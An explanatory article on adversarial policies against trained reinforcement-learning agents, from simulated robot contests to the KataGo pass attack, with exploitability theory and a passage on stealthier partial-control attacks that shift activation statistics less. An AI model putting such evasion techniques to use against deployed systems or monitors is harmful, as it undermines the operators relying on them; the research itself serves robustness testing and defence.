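# Adversarial opponents and worst-case disturbances that defeat trained agents

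## What does it mean for a trained agent to converge, and what counts as breaking it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to favor actions that earn more reward. This method has produced Go programs that beat the best human professionals and legged robots that keep their footing after a shove. These agents reach their goals from almost every situation their developers try. Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for exceptions, such as an opponent, a sequence of pushes or a sensor error that makes a particular agent fail reliably. The terms for these failures come partly from dynamical systems theory and partly from game theory.

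### Policies, loops and basins

Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Today the rule is usually a neural network, and most deployed systems run a frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change. Once it runs, policy and environment form a closed loop: each action changes the environment, and the changed environment supplies the next observation. Write $x_k$ for the state at step $k$, $\pi$ for the policy and $f$ for the rules, such as the laws of physics, that turn a state and an action into the next state. The loop is then

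$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k)).$$

With $\pi$ frozen, only the state varies from step to step. Leaving chance aside, the starting state settles everything that follows.

Convergence is like a marble settling in a bowl. A marble released anywhere inside the bowl eventually comes to rest at the bottom, while one released beyond the rim rolls off somewhere else. The bottom is the target set, the outcomes that the system tends to reach. The basin of attraction is the set of release points from which the marble gets there. For a walking robot, the target set is the upright postures, and the basin is every combination of posture and speed from which the controller recovers. For a game-playing program, the target set is the won games, and the basin is the positions from which the program goes on to win against a given opponent.

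Control theorists usually describe convergence in terms of the region of attraction. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) defines it, for a loop whose resting point is $x = 0$, as all the starting points from which $\|x(k)\|$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. It is hard to prove where the region's edge lies for a neural network, but one can estimate it by sampling. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 40-second simulations from each of 80,979 starting states. A policy trained on a linear model stabilised that model from about 33% of the states, but stabilised a model of the laboratory system from only 20%. A policy trained on the laboratory model stabilised that model from 57%. These percentages depend on the region sampled, which the experimenters grew outwards from starting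 points that had already worked, but the comparison still shows that the region of attraction depends on the environment as well as the policy.

### Convergence despite which perturbations?

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger basin, even when perturbed along the way. His simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate towards the answer. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, the next steps correct it. Colliding billiard balls don't meet the definition, because moving one ball changes the final arrangement of the whole table.

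Flint measures robustness by how many dimensions of a system one can perturb, and by how much, before the tendency to converge disappears. Every converging system has such limits, and they depend on what is perturbed. The square-root program tolerates changes to one variable, but a change elsewhere in its code may crash it. A ball in a valley recovers from a change in position or speed, but not from being reshaped into a cube. A self-driving car may recover after being suddenly moved to another part of the road, yet fail when a few critical bits in its memory flip.

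A claim that a system converges "despite perturbations" is incomplete unless it lists the perturbations. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, a formal treatment of Flint's idea, includes them in its definition of robustness. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A pattern $p$ is robust for a property $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if, placed in any context in $C$, it eventually produces a grid with property $P$. The basin is the largest such $C$. Mathematical guarantees for trained policies have the same form. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) derives a bound for an agent that controls a pendulum. If the starting state shifts by less than a computed amount, the final state shifts by no more than 0.05. This guarantee covers only changes to the starting state, so it does not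 apply if the motor weakens halfway through the swing.

### Three ways to break the loop

The simplest way to make a system miss its target is to change only its starting state, $x_0$. The loop stays the same, so a failure shows that the new starting state lies outside the basin. Two attacks of this kind are placing the marble beyond the rim and giving a Go program a board position that its own play would never have reached.

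An attacker can also disturb the system on its way. A single push adds less than one might think, since after the push the marble behaves exactly as if someone had released it from its new position at its new speed. If that state lies inside the basin, the marble still reaches the bottom. Repeated pushes are a different matter. Each may be too weak to do harm alone, but pushes in time with the marble's swing add up until it clears the rim. With sensor errors $\delta_k$ and outside forces $w_k$, the loop becomes

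$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k + \delta_k), w_k).$$

The attacker must keep $\delta_k$ and $w_k$ within stated limits, because a large enough force would topple any system. Starting in the original basin no longer guarantees recovery. The guarantee holds only for the smaller set of states from which the system recovers under every disturbance sequence that the limits permit.

Another way to break convergence in a game is to change the other agent. The opponent's policy is part of $f$, so a new opponent changes the shape of the bowl, and an opening position that led to a win against one player may lead to a loss against another. No force acts from outside, and the starting position can be ordinary. The Game of Life essay uses the term "embedded perturbations" for trouble that is already part of the system, such as a moving pattern on course to collide with the one under study. A hostile opponent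 fits that description well because it can do only what the rules allow every player to do.

### Self-play and circles of strength

Agents for competitive games commonly train by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) describes self-play as a loop that searches for a new agent that beats the current one, makes it the current agent, and repeats. One advantage of self-play is that it keeps the opponent about as strong as the learner. A learner that wins every game against a much weaker opponent gets almost no signal about how to improve.

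The self-play loop relies on the assumption that if version 10 beats version 9, and version 9 beat version 8, then version 10 ought to beat version 8 too. Game theorists call a game transitive when that inference holds. In the definition that Balduzzi and colleagues use, every agent $v$ in a transitive game has a rating $r(v)$, and the result of $v$ against $w$ is $r(v) - r(w)$. Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating, because each move beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. Self-play there can cycle, with each version beating its predecessor while overall strength stays the same. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game between parametrised agents splits into a transitive part plus a cyclic part.

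The cyclic part matters more in some games than in others. *GARIP* (2026) tests a change to self-play that damps the cycles, and the change made agents harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello. In a piece-drop game on a three-by-four board, where plain self-play does not cycle, it produced the agents that were hardest to exploit. Fictitious self-play, an older remedy, overcomes the cycles by training against an even mixture of all earlier versions of the agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that this can waste many games on opponents too weak to teach anything.

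There are still two reasons to expect self-play to give robust agents, but neither settles how a particular trained program will fare, because a real training run is finite and its search for a better agent is approximate. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. They also cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games such as Go grow more transitive as the players get better, which would confine the circles mostly to weak play.

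### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Win rates and ratings describe an agent's average performance over some typical range of opponents. Its worst-case performance is how well it does against the most damaging opponent allowed. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock and a player who chooses at random both break even against a field that plays the three moves equally often. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the rock player loses every round, while the random player still breaks even.

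Exploitability puts a number on the difference. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the game value $v^*$, which is what perfect play guarantees, and subtract what the policy $\pi$ earns against its best response, the opponent that holds it to the lowest score:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} v(\pi, \pi').$$

Their measure averages this gap over the two player positions. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, always playing rock has a gap of 1 and random play has a gap of 0.

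A strong opponent can fail to show how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, Timbers and colleagues matched an agent trained by reinforcement learning against a near-equilibrium strategy. The near-equilibrium strategy beat the agent but won only about 30% as much as the best response would have. It plays safely against every opponent, so it leaves most of a particular opponent's mistakes unpunished. Finding an agent's worst case therefore takes an opponent built to exploit that agent.

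### From a game to a single-agent problem

Building that opponent is easier than it sounds when the policy under attack, the victim, has stopped learning. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, who attacked simulated robots in two-player contests, set out the reduction. They begin with a two-player Markov game,

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

where $\alpha$ marks the adversary and $\nu$ the victim. $S$ is the set of states and $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each player. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state once both have acted, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are their rewards. While both players learn, neither faces a stable problem, since the best reply today may be a poor one after the other side's next update.

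Now freeze the victim at policy $\pi_\nu$. In each state $s$ its action is a draw from a fixed distribution, $a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and one can fold that draw into the rules of the game:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s').$$

What remains is $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, a Markov decision process, which is the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning. From the adversary's side, the victim is now part of the physics. (A victim with memory fits the same scheme if its memory counts as part of the state.) The adversary's task is to choose actions that maximise its own discounted reward,

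$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the adversary's reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ weights early rewards more heavily than late ones. In a zero-sum game, whatever the adversary gains the victim loses.

Gleave and colleagues let the attacker sample the victim's actions without limit but not inspect its weights. The attacker may therefore know the rules $T$ perfectly and still not know $T_\alpha$, which depends on the victim's unknown policy, so it has to learn by playing. They argue that a frozen victim is realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also means that a weakness, once found, can be exploited until the developers retrain the model.

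The same reduction works for sensor attacks. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that every fixed policy has an optimal sensor-corrupting adversary by constructing a decision process in which the adversary's action is the false reading. But *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) shows that the defender does not always have a best policy against the best such adversary if its policies can react only to the current observation.

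### Why a failed attack proves little

The best response to an agent is by definition at least as damaging as any trained adversary, so the amount an adversary wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If an attack fails, the agent may still have a weakness that the search didn't find within its budget.

Timbers and colleagues measured how loose the bound can be, using simple poker strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always calls, their learned attacker recovered 69% of the true value, while an older search method with built-in poker knowledge recovered 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker recovered 99% and the older method 65%. Using only one of the two methods would have badly underestimated the exploitability of one of these players.

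The chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues is more worrying because the attacker's failure against some versions of the agent doesn't show that they were sound. The attacker learned to beat the agent after 50,000 batches of the agent's training but found no way to beat versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of signal, because the attacker started from a random network and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. The agents were also weak. Without search, the network could not beat the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish.

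Researchers can tighten the bound by attacking in several ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers by different methods and keeps the most successful, but still labels the result a lower bound. Having only a lower bound also makes trends hard to interpret. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a learned attacker played against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and its average reward fell from about 1.0 per round to about 0.25 as Solly trained for longer. Solly probably did become harder to exploit, but the attacker may also have become worse at finding the remaining weaknesses. Exact figures would separate the two explanations, and Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for five large games. Go, with roughly $10^{170}$ positions, is far too large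 for such calculations.

In games without hidden information, exploitability is a coarse measure even when one can compute it. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to a single line of play has the same exploitability, the maximum, as a program that always resigns. They suggest looking at how much training an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues similarly reason that the Go program KataGo must have weaknesses, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so they record how much effort it takes to find one along with the win rate. They also look for a circle, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Without the circle, the adversary might just be a better Go program.

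## How do opponents that never stand up beat trained simulated robots?

Gleave and colleagues found a circle of this kind in simulated wrestling and football, where one would expect the better player to win. They wanted an attack that a real opponent could carry out, so they asked whether an opponent could make a trained policy fail just by the way it moved. Most earlier attacks on trained agents altered the agent's input directly, for instance by adding noise to the pixels of an image. A pedestrian can't do that to a self-driving car's camera, and a trader can't rewrite other people's orders in a market feed, but both can act in ways that change what the victim observes.

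### Four contests

They took their games and their victims from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who had built contests between pairs of robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Gleave and colleagues used four:

- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between two humanoids. The goalkeeper wins if the ball stays out, provided it remains near its goal.
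- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker wins if it doesn't get there.
- Sumo Humans puts two humanoids in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules for four-legged bodies.

Each policy uses a list of numbers, rather than camera images, to compute how to move. The list gives the position, velocity and contact forces of the robot's own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

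The victims were eleven policies that Bansal and colleagues had released. Each had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million simulation steps by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Blockers learned to raise a hand to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. One sumo wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Bansal and colleagues also tested a sumo policy alone, outside the ring, in simulated wind, with zeros in the part of its input that normally describes the opponent. It stayed upright, although its training had included no wind.

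### Winning from the floor

Gleave and colleagues held each victim's policy fixed and trained an adversary against it with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The adversary received a single reward at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Nothing in that reward encouraged it to stand, run or block. Training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. They repeated the training from five random starting points and kept the best adversary for each victim.

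In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of episodes, while the ordinary blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47%. The adversary dropped to the ground and stayed there in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. The adversarial goalkeepers in Kick and Defend also stayed on the floor, and they beat most of their victims more often than the ordinary goalkeepers did.

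An adversary can't win Sumo Humans by lying down, because a player that falls loses. Instead, the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best ordinary opponent did. Having to stay up apparently left it with fewer harmful postures.

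Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule that affects these figures. In the original sumo game, a player that fell before its opponent had touched it got a draw. They counted such a fall as a loss, to allow attacks that work without contact.

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker could nearly double its win rate by switching to a different policy, so self-play had not reached a Nash equilibrium. It may have settled at a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change to its own policy. The adversary started from a random network, so its search was not limited to policies close to ordinary play. Retraining the runner against this adversary makes the adversary less effective, but a new search then finds another.

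### Would any strange opponent do?

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost simply because they had only met competent opponents. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. In You Shall Not Pass, both opponents won less than 1% of games. The runner can therefore handle a limp or thrashing body in front of it, and the adversary's win rate depends on the particular postures it found.

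Both opponents also won less than 1% of games in sumo, but this result is less informative for the humanoids, because a limp humanoid falls over and loses by the rules, however badly the victim would have coped with a strange opponent that stayed up. In Kick and Defend, the two won as many as 30% to 50% of games. The goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so some of the adversary's wins in that game probably come from poor shooting that it didn't cause.

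Gleave and colleagues conclude that most victims are robust to unfamiliar observations unless someone has optimised those observations to do harm. The best evidence for this comes from the game You Shall Not Pass, which has only one victim.

### Blindfolding the victim

Even an opponent that lies on the ground might win by getting in the way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by making a blindfolded copy of each victim. They replaced the numbers describing the opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a match and changed nothing else. They then ran the same adversary against both versions of the victim.

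The blindfolded runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, as one would expect when a runner can't tell where its opponent is. But it won 99% of the time against the adversary, while the sighted runner had won only 14%. The adversary's body was just as much in the way in both cases, so its effect must have come through what the runner observed. The trend was similar in the other games, though less clear.

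These results form a cycle, so no single rating could rank the four players. The adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker (53% to 47%), the ordinary blocker beats the blindfolded runner, and the blindfolded runner beats the adversary. The adversary is therefore effective against one policy but a very poor blocker otherwise.

An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can ignore information it has no use for, so extra information never makes it worse off on average. The blindfold result shows that this does not hold for a trained network. The network computes its joint commands from all its inputs, and nothing in training forces the commands that keep the robot balanced to depend only on its own body. In self-play, the opponent's joints moved within a familiar range, where their influence on the runner's legs was useful or at least harmless.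 An adversary can search for postures outside that range that make the runner stumble. This explanation fits the blindfold result well, though Gleave and colleagues did not trace a stumble through the network step by step.

In the wind test, Bansal and colleagues put zeros in the part of the wrestler's input that describes the opponent, so they tested its balance without the input that the adversary uses to attack. The wrestler could therefore recover from the wind and still be easy to topple by showing it an opponent in the wrong posture.

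### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues then recorded the victim's activations, the values that the units inside its policy network take while it runs. They took 128 values per step from the network's two hidden layers, over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from matches against one ordinary opponent. The model describes these activations as a sum of 20 bell-shaped clusters and assigns a likelihood to any new set of activations, so it can measure how unusual the victim's internal state is.

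The adversary produced the least likely activations, though the random opponent's were only slightly more likely. Ordinary opponents that the model had not been fitted to produced activations almost as likely as held-out data from the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where their activations were as unlikely as the random opponent's.

Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that the adversary pushes the victim's network away from the states it occupied in training. That is probably true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the random opponent pushed the network nearly as far and almost never won at You Shall Not Pass. A monitor that flagged unusual activations would therefore catch the adversary, but also many harmless opponents.

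A two-dimensional t-SNE map, which places similar points near one another, shows the activations of one Kick and Defend victim. Its activations against the adversary lay apart from those against the ordinary opponent and were more widely scattered than those against the random opponent. The scatter is weak evidence, since t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances.

### Do more observed dimensions make a victim easier to attack?

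Image classifiers seem to become more vulnerable to adversarial inputs as the number of input dimensions grows. Gleave and colleagues hypothesized that policies likewise become more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the victim's input numbers through its own body. An Ant's joint positions take up 15 numbers and a Humanoid's 24. As the hypothesis predicts, the adversaries won far less often in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans.

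The two games differ in more than the number of dimensions, however. A four-legged body is much harder to tip over than a two-legged one, so an attack that works by making the victim stumble should be less effective against it. The results could have come out this way even if the number of dimensions had no effect. A cleaner test would keep the Humanoid body and hide some of the opponent's joints from the victim, so that the adversary controlled 5, 10 or 20 of the numbers the victim observes while the difficulty of balancing stayed the same.

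Draws also make vulnerability harder to measure. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) reports that an Ant victim can easily get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent. This makes winning so hard that the paper's adversaries ended up playing for draws. The best of them won only 2% or 3% of Sumo Ants matches, but they drew so many that the victim won about 20%, compared with 44% against an ordinary opponent. The Ant victim therefore looks almost immune if only the adversary's wins are counted, even though its own win rate fell by more than half. The claim that more dimensions bring more vulnerability may be right, but these two games can't settle it.

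### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui and colleagues mainly wanted a stronger attack. Because an adversary that learns only from its own matches gets little information about how the victim would react in new situations, they trained a second network, the imitator, to copy the victim from recorded matches. They trained a third network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the victim's, and trained the imitator to fool it. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's next action $\tilde{a}^\nu_t$, and the adversary chooses its own action based on the state and that prediction, $\pi^\alpha(a^\alpha_t \mid s_t, \tilde{a}^\nu_t)$. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to reduce the adversary's reward, so that the adversary prepares for a somewhat stronger victim than the real one.

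Bui and colleagues also change the adversary's reward from the one in the original attack. Following an attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2021, they reward the adversary for its own success minus the victim's. They ran all the methods on the same four games for 1,000 matches each. In the table, the first figure is the opponent's win rate and the second is its combined rate of wins and draws. The last column is the enhanced version.

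| Game | Ordinary opponent | Original attack (2019) | Guo and colleagues' attack (2021) | Imitation attack (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% / 29% | 48% / 49% | 80% / 80% | 89% / 90% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% / 38% | 56% / 56% | 68% / 68% | 67% / 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% / 7% | 22% / 61% | 36% / 77% | 72% / 87% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% / 56% | 10% / 41% | 2% / 81% | 3% / 80% |

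The results changed most in Sumo Humans, where the original attack won 22% of matches in this rerun and the imitation attack won 72% against the same victim. The new adversary kneels more steadily, on both knees, and dodges the victim's charges. So the earlier weak results in games where the adversary has to stay upright came at least partly from a weak search. In You Shall Not Pass, however, the imitator did not improve on the 2021 attack.

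The rerun is also a reason to be cautious about the original figures. In You Shall Not Pass, Bui and colleagues found that the original attack won 56% of games, where Gleave and colleagues reported 86%, and that the ordinary blocker won 38% instead of 47%. Picking the best of five training runs may explain some of the gap for the attack. In Sumo Humans, the difference probably has more to do with the rules. The many draws suggest that Bui and colleagues kept the original rule that a player who falls untouched gets a draw.

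To see how much the prediction contributes, they blinded the trained adversaries by setting everything they observed about the victim to zero. In Sumo Humans the original attack's win rate fell from 22% to 0%, while the enhanced imitation attack only dropped from 72% to 66%, since it could still use the imitator's forecasts. The ordinary blocker in You Shall Not Pass collapsed from 38% to 1%, but the original adversary kept 48% of its 56%. Most of what that adversary does on the floor works without watching the runner at all. (The Kick and Defend figures are the same with and without blinding for every method, which looks like a copying error.)

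### Attacking with partial control

A robot lying in a heap is easy to spot, and an attacker who has hijacked someone else's robot may not control it all the time. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, put both points into one formula. At each step the opponent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise:

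$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s).$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ this is the original attack, and with $\epsilon = 0$ there is no attack. Liu and colleagues prove that the attacker can change the victim's expected total reward by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They use this bound to explain why a small amount of control does limited harm.

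The bound is too loose to be reassuring in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Gleave and colleagues used, the victim's total reward cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, while the bound allows a change of $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. If the attacker controls more than one step in 200, the bound does not rule out the victim losing all its reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

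Their more informative experiments used RoboSumo, a set of sumo games for many-legged robots, and scored the attacker against victims with no special defence. The attacker scored 0.59 when it controlled 30% of steps, 0.78 at 70% and 0.90 with full control. If a draw counts as half a win, as it does in their scores for victims, two evenly matched players would each score 0.5. The attacker therefore gains little at 30% and does most of its damage when it controls most of the steps.

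Partial control makes an attack harder to notice. Liu and colleagues compared a constrained adversary, which acted on 20% of steps, with an unconstrained one that won equally often. The constrained adversary shifted the distribution of the victim's observations much less. An opponent can evidently do some harm while behaving normally most of the time, so contorted postures are only one way to attack. Because the two adversaries had the same win rate, the comparison doesn't show that a full-strength attack can be hidden.

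### An attacker outside the game

In all of these attacks, the adversary is the victim's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses adversaries that belong to no side in the victims' task but share the map or road with them. These are neutral units in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, or extra cars in a driving simulator.

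A neutral attacker usually can't observe the victim's reward and sees only part of the scene, so Peng and colleagues rewarded it for events that lead victims to fail, mainly damage to the victims and delays to their task. The attacker can't measure those events at every step, so the team trained a network with memory to estimate the reward at each step from partial observations. The estimates over an episode add up to a score for its final result. On a battle map with eight soldiers a side, this estimated reward cut the victims' win rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for a conventional reward.

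The victims' win rates fell steeply in every setting. They dropped from 100% to 4% with one soldier a side, from 95% to 8% with eight a side, and from 96% to 0% with mixed teams of ten. A single large walker fighting thirty small creatures went from 100% to 10%. In simulated driving, win rates fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. Peng and colleagues summarise the results as a fall to 10% or less, but their driving results contradict this. They also report that adding adversaries made the attack stronger and that victims with harder tasks were easier to defeat.

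The attack needs less access than earlier ones and has a large effect, but it is much less clear why it works. Peng and colleagues compare victims under attack with victims not under attack, without testing neutral units that move at random or stand still. Gleave and colleagues used such opponents to show that the mere presence of a strange opponent was harmless in You Shall Not Pass. Without that test, the extra units may be doing harm simply by taking up space. In the intersection scenario, one victim faces three adversarial cars, which can block the junction without misleading the victim's policy. Adding neutral cars and hiding them from the victim would help to separate obstruction from the confusion that brought down the runner in You Shall Not Pass.

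## How do weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

The simulated runners and wrestlers were not especially good at their games, and a runner needs only slightly wrong joint commands to fall over. Wang and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In Go, the victim also has to choose a plainly bad move to lose. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

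### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points is alive, because the opponent can never fill both. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones remain on the board.

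A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go, require no such agreement. Each player scores one point for every stone on the board and one for every empty point in a region that touches only that player's colour. An empty region that touches both colours scores for neither player, so a few dead stones that nobody has captured can cancel a large territory. White also gets a bonus for moving second, which is 6.5 points in these experiments.

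### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Without search, KataGo plays straight from the policy head. With search, it builds a tree of possible continuations by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each visit walks down the tree and adds one more position to it. When the program itself is to move at position $x$, the walk takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

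$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, \hat\pi(c \mid x)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average win estimate over the part of the tree that starts with $c$, $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the policy head's probability for $c$, and $S$ is the number of positions in that part of the tree. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, the second favours rarely tried moves to which the policy head gives a high probability, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance. When the opponent is to move, the walk uses the same formula from the opponent's side, so KataGo predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. After the last visit, it usually plays the move it has explored most.

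KataGo learns by self-play. Its policy head learns to imitate the search results, and its value head learns to predict who won the game. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest network that had a reliable rating in 2022. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, or one of the hundred best players in Europe. With more than 128 search visits per move it is superhuman, and at 512 it is rated over 600 points above the world's best player.

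These estimates come from chaining together results between programs, which assumes that ratings are transitive. The attack violates that assumption, but the chain includes only programs that play ordinary Go. It starts from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

### Training against a single opponent

To the adversary, a frozen victim is part of the environment, as in the reduction by Gleave and colleagues. In Go, the adversary can also look ahead in that environment. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see the victim network's output for any board position but cannot inspect the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access.

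Ordinary tree search would use this access badly, because it would predict the victim's replies with the adversary's own network, which plays nothing like KataGo. Wang and colleagues changed the search to draw moves from the victim's policy head whenever it is the victim's turn. This takes little compute and exactly models a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates the strength of one that does. A recursive version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, which is accurate but multiplies the compute by the number of visits the victim uses.

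The adversary trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method called victim-play. It learns only from the positions where it moves, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation. It starts with random weights, partly because the attacker can't copy KataGo's and partly to make it explore strange play instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo.

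A random player almost never beats KataGo, so the adversary could have failed for lack of a learning signal, as Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker did. Wang and colleagues used KataGo's training method, which also teaches the network to predict details such as which player will end up owning each point, so the adversary could learn something even from a lost game. They also trained it on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers have released its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weaker version and move on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50%.

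### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, compared with at least 15,881 days for KataGo, so the adversary used at most about 0.13% as much computation.

FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the attackers worked, has published their games with commentary, and its *Pass attack* explains the strategy. The adversary secures a small territory in one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could capture most of these stones and win by a huge margin. Instead it passes before it has finished securing its area, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner because there are no KataGo stones in it, while KataGo gets nothing for the open areas where the adversary's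 stones still stand.

Wang and colleagues checked 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86 points one move later. The adversary's value head predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's value head was so wrong because self-play had not produced games like these.

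A small amount of search stops this attack. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Modelling the victim's search exactly raised it to 88% at 8 visits but only to 8% at 16, and from 32 visits the attack failed altogether. This is probably because, once a line of play ends with two passes, the search uses the true result from the rules instead of relying on the value head.

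Fairly simple play could also exploit the weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random moves near the edge of the board, and it won 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. An earlier KataGo network, about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to random moves without search. By contrast, random movement almost never beat the runner in You Shall Not Pass.

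### A loss on a technicality?

Many Go players objected that the adversary had only exploited a scoring convention. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, and KataGo would have won easily. Some suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned to play more like a human.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off every feature designed to make KataGo play like a human, so it lost under the rules they had set it to use, which it had also trained with. KataGo trains on many sets of rules, and its network receives the current set as an input. The set Wang and colleagues used made up a larger part of its training than any other. KataGo's creator, David Wu, put that share at a few percent, or 10% to 20% counting sets that differ only in details that shouldn't matter here, such as whether players may capture their own stones.

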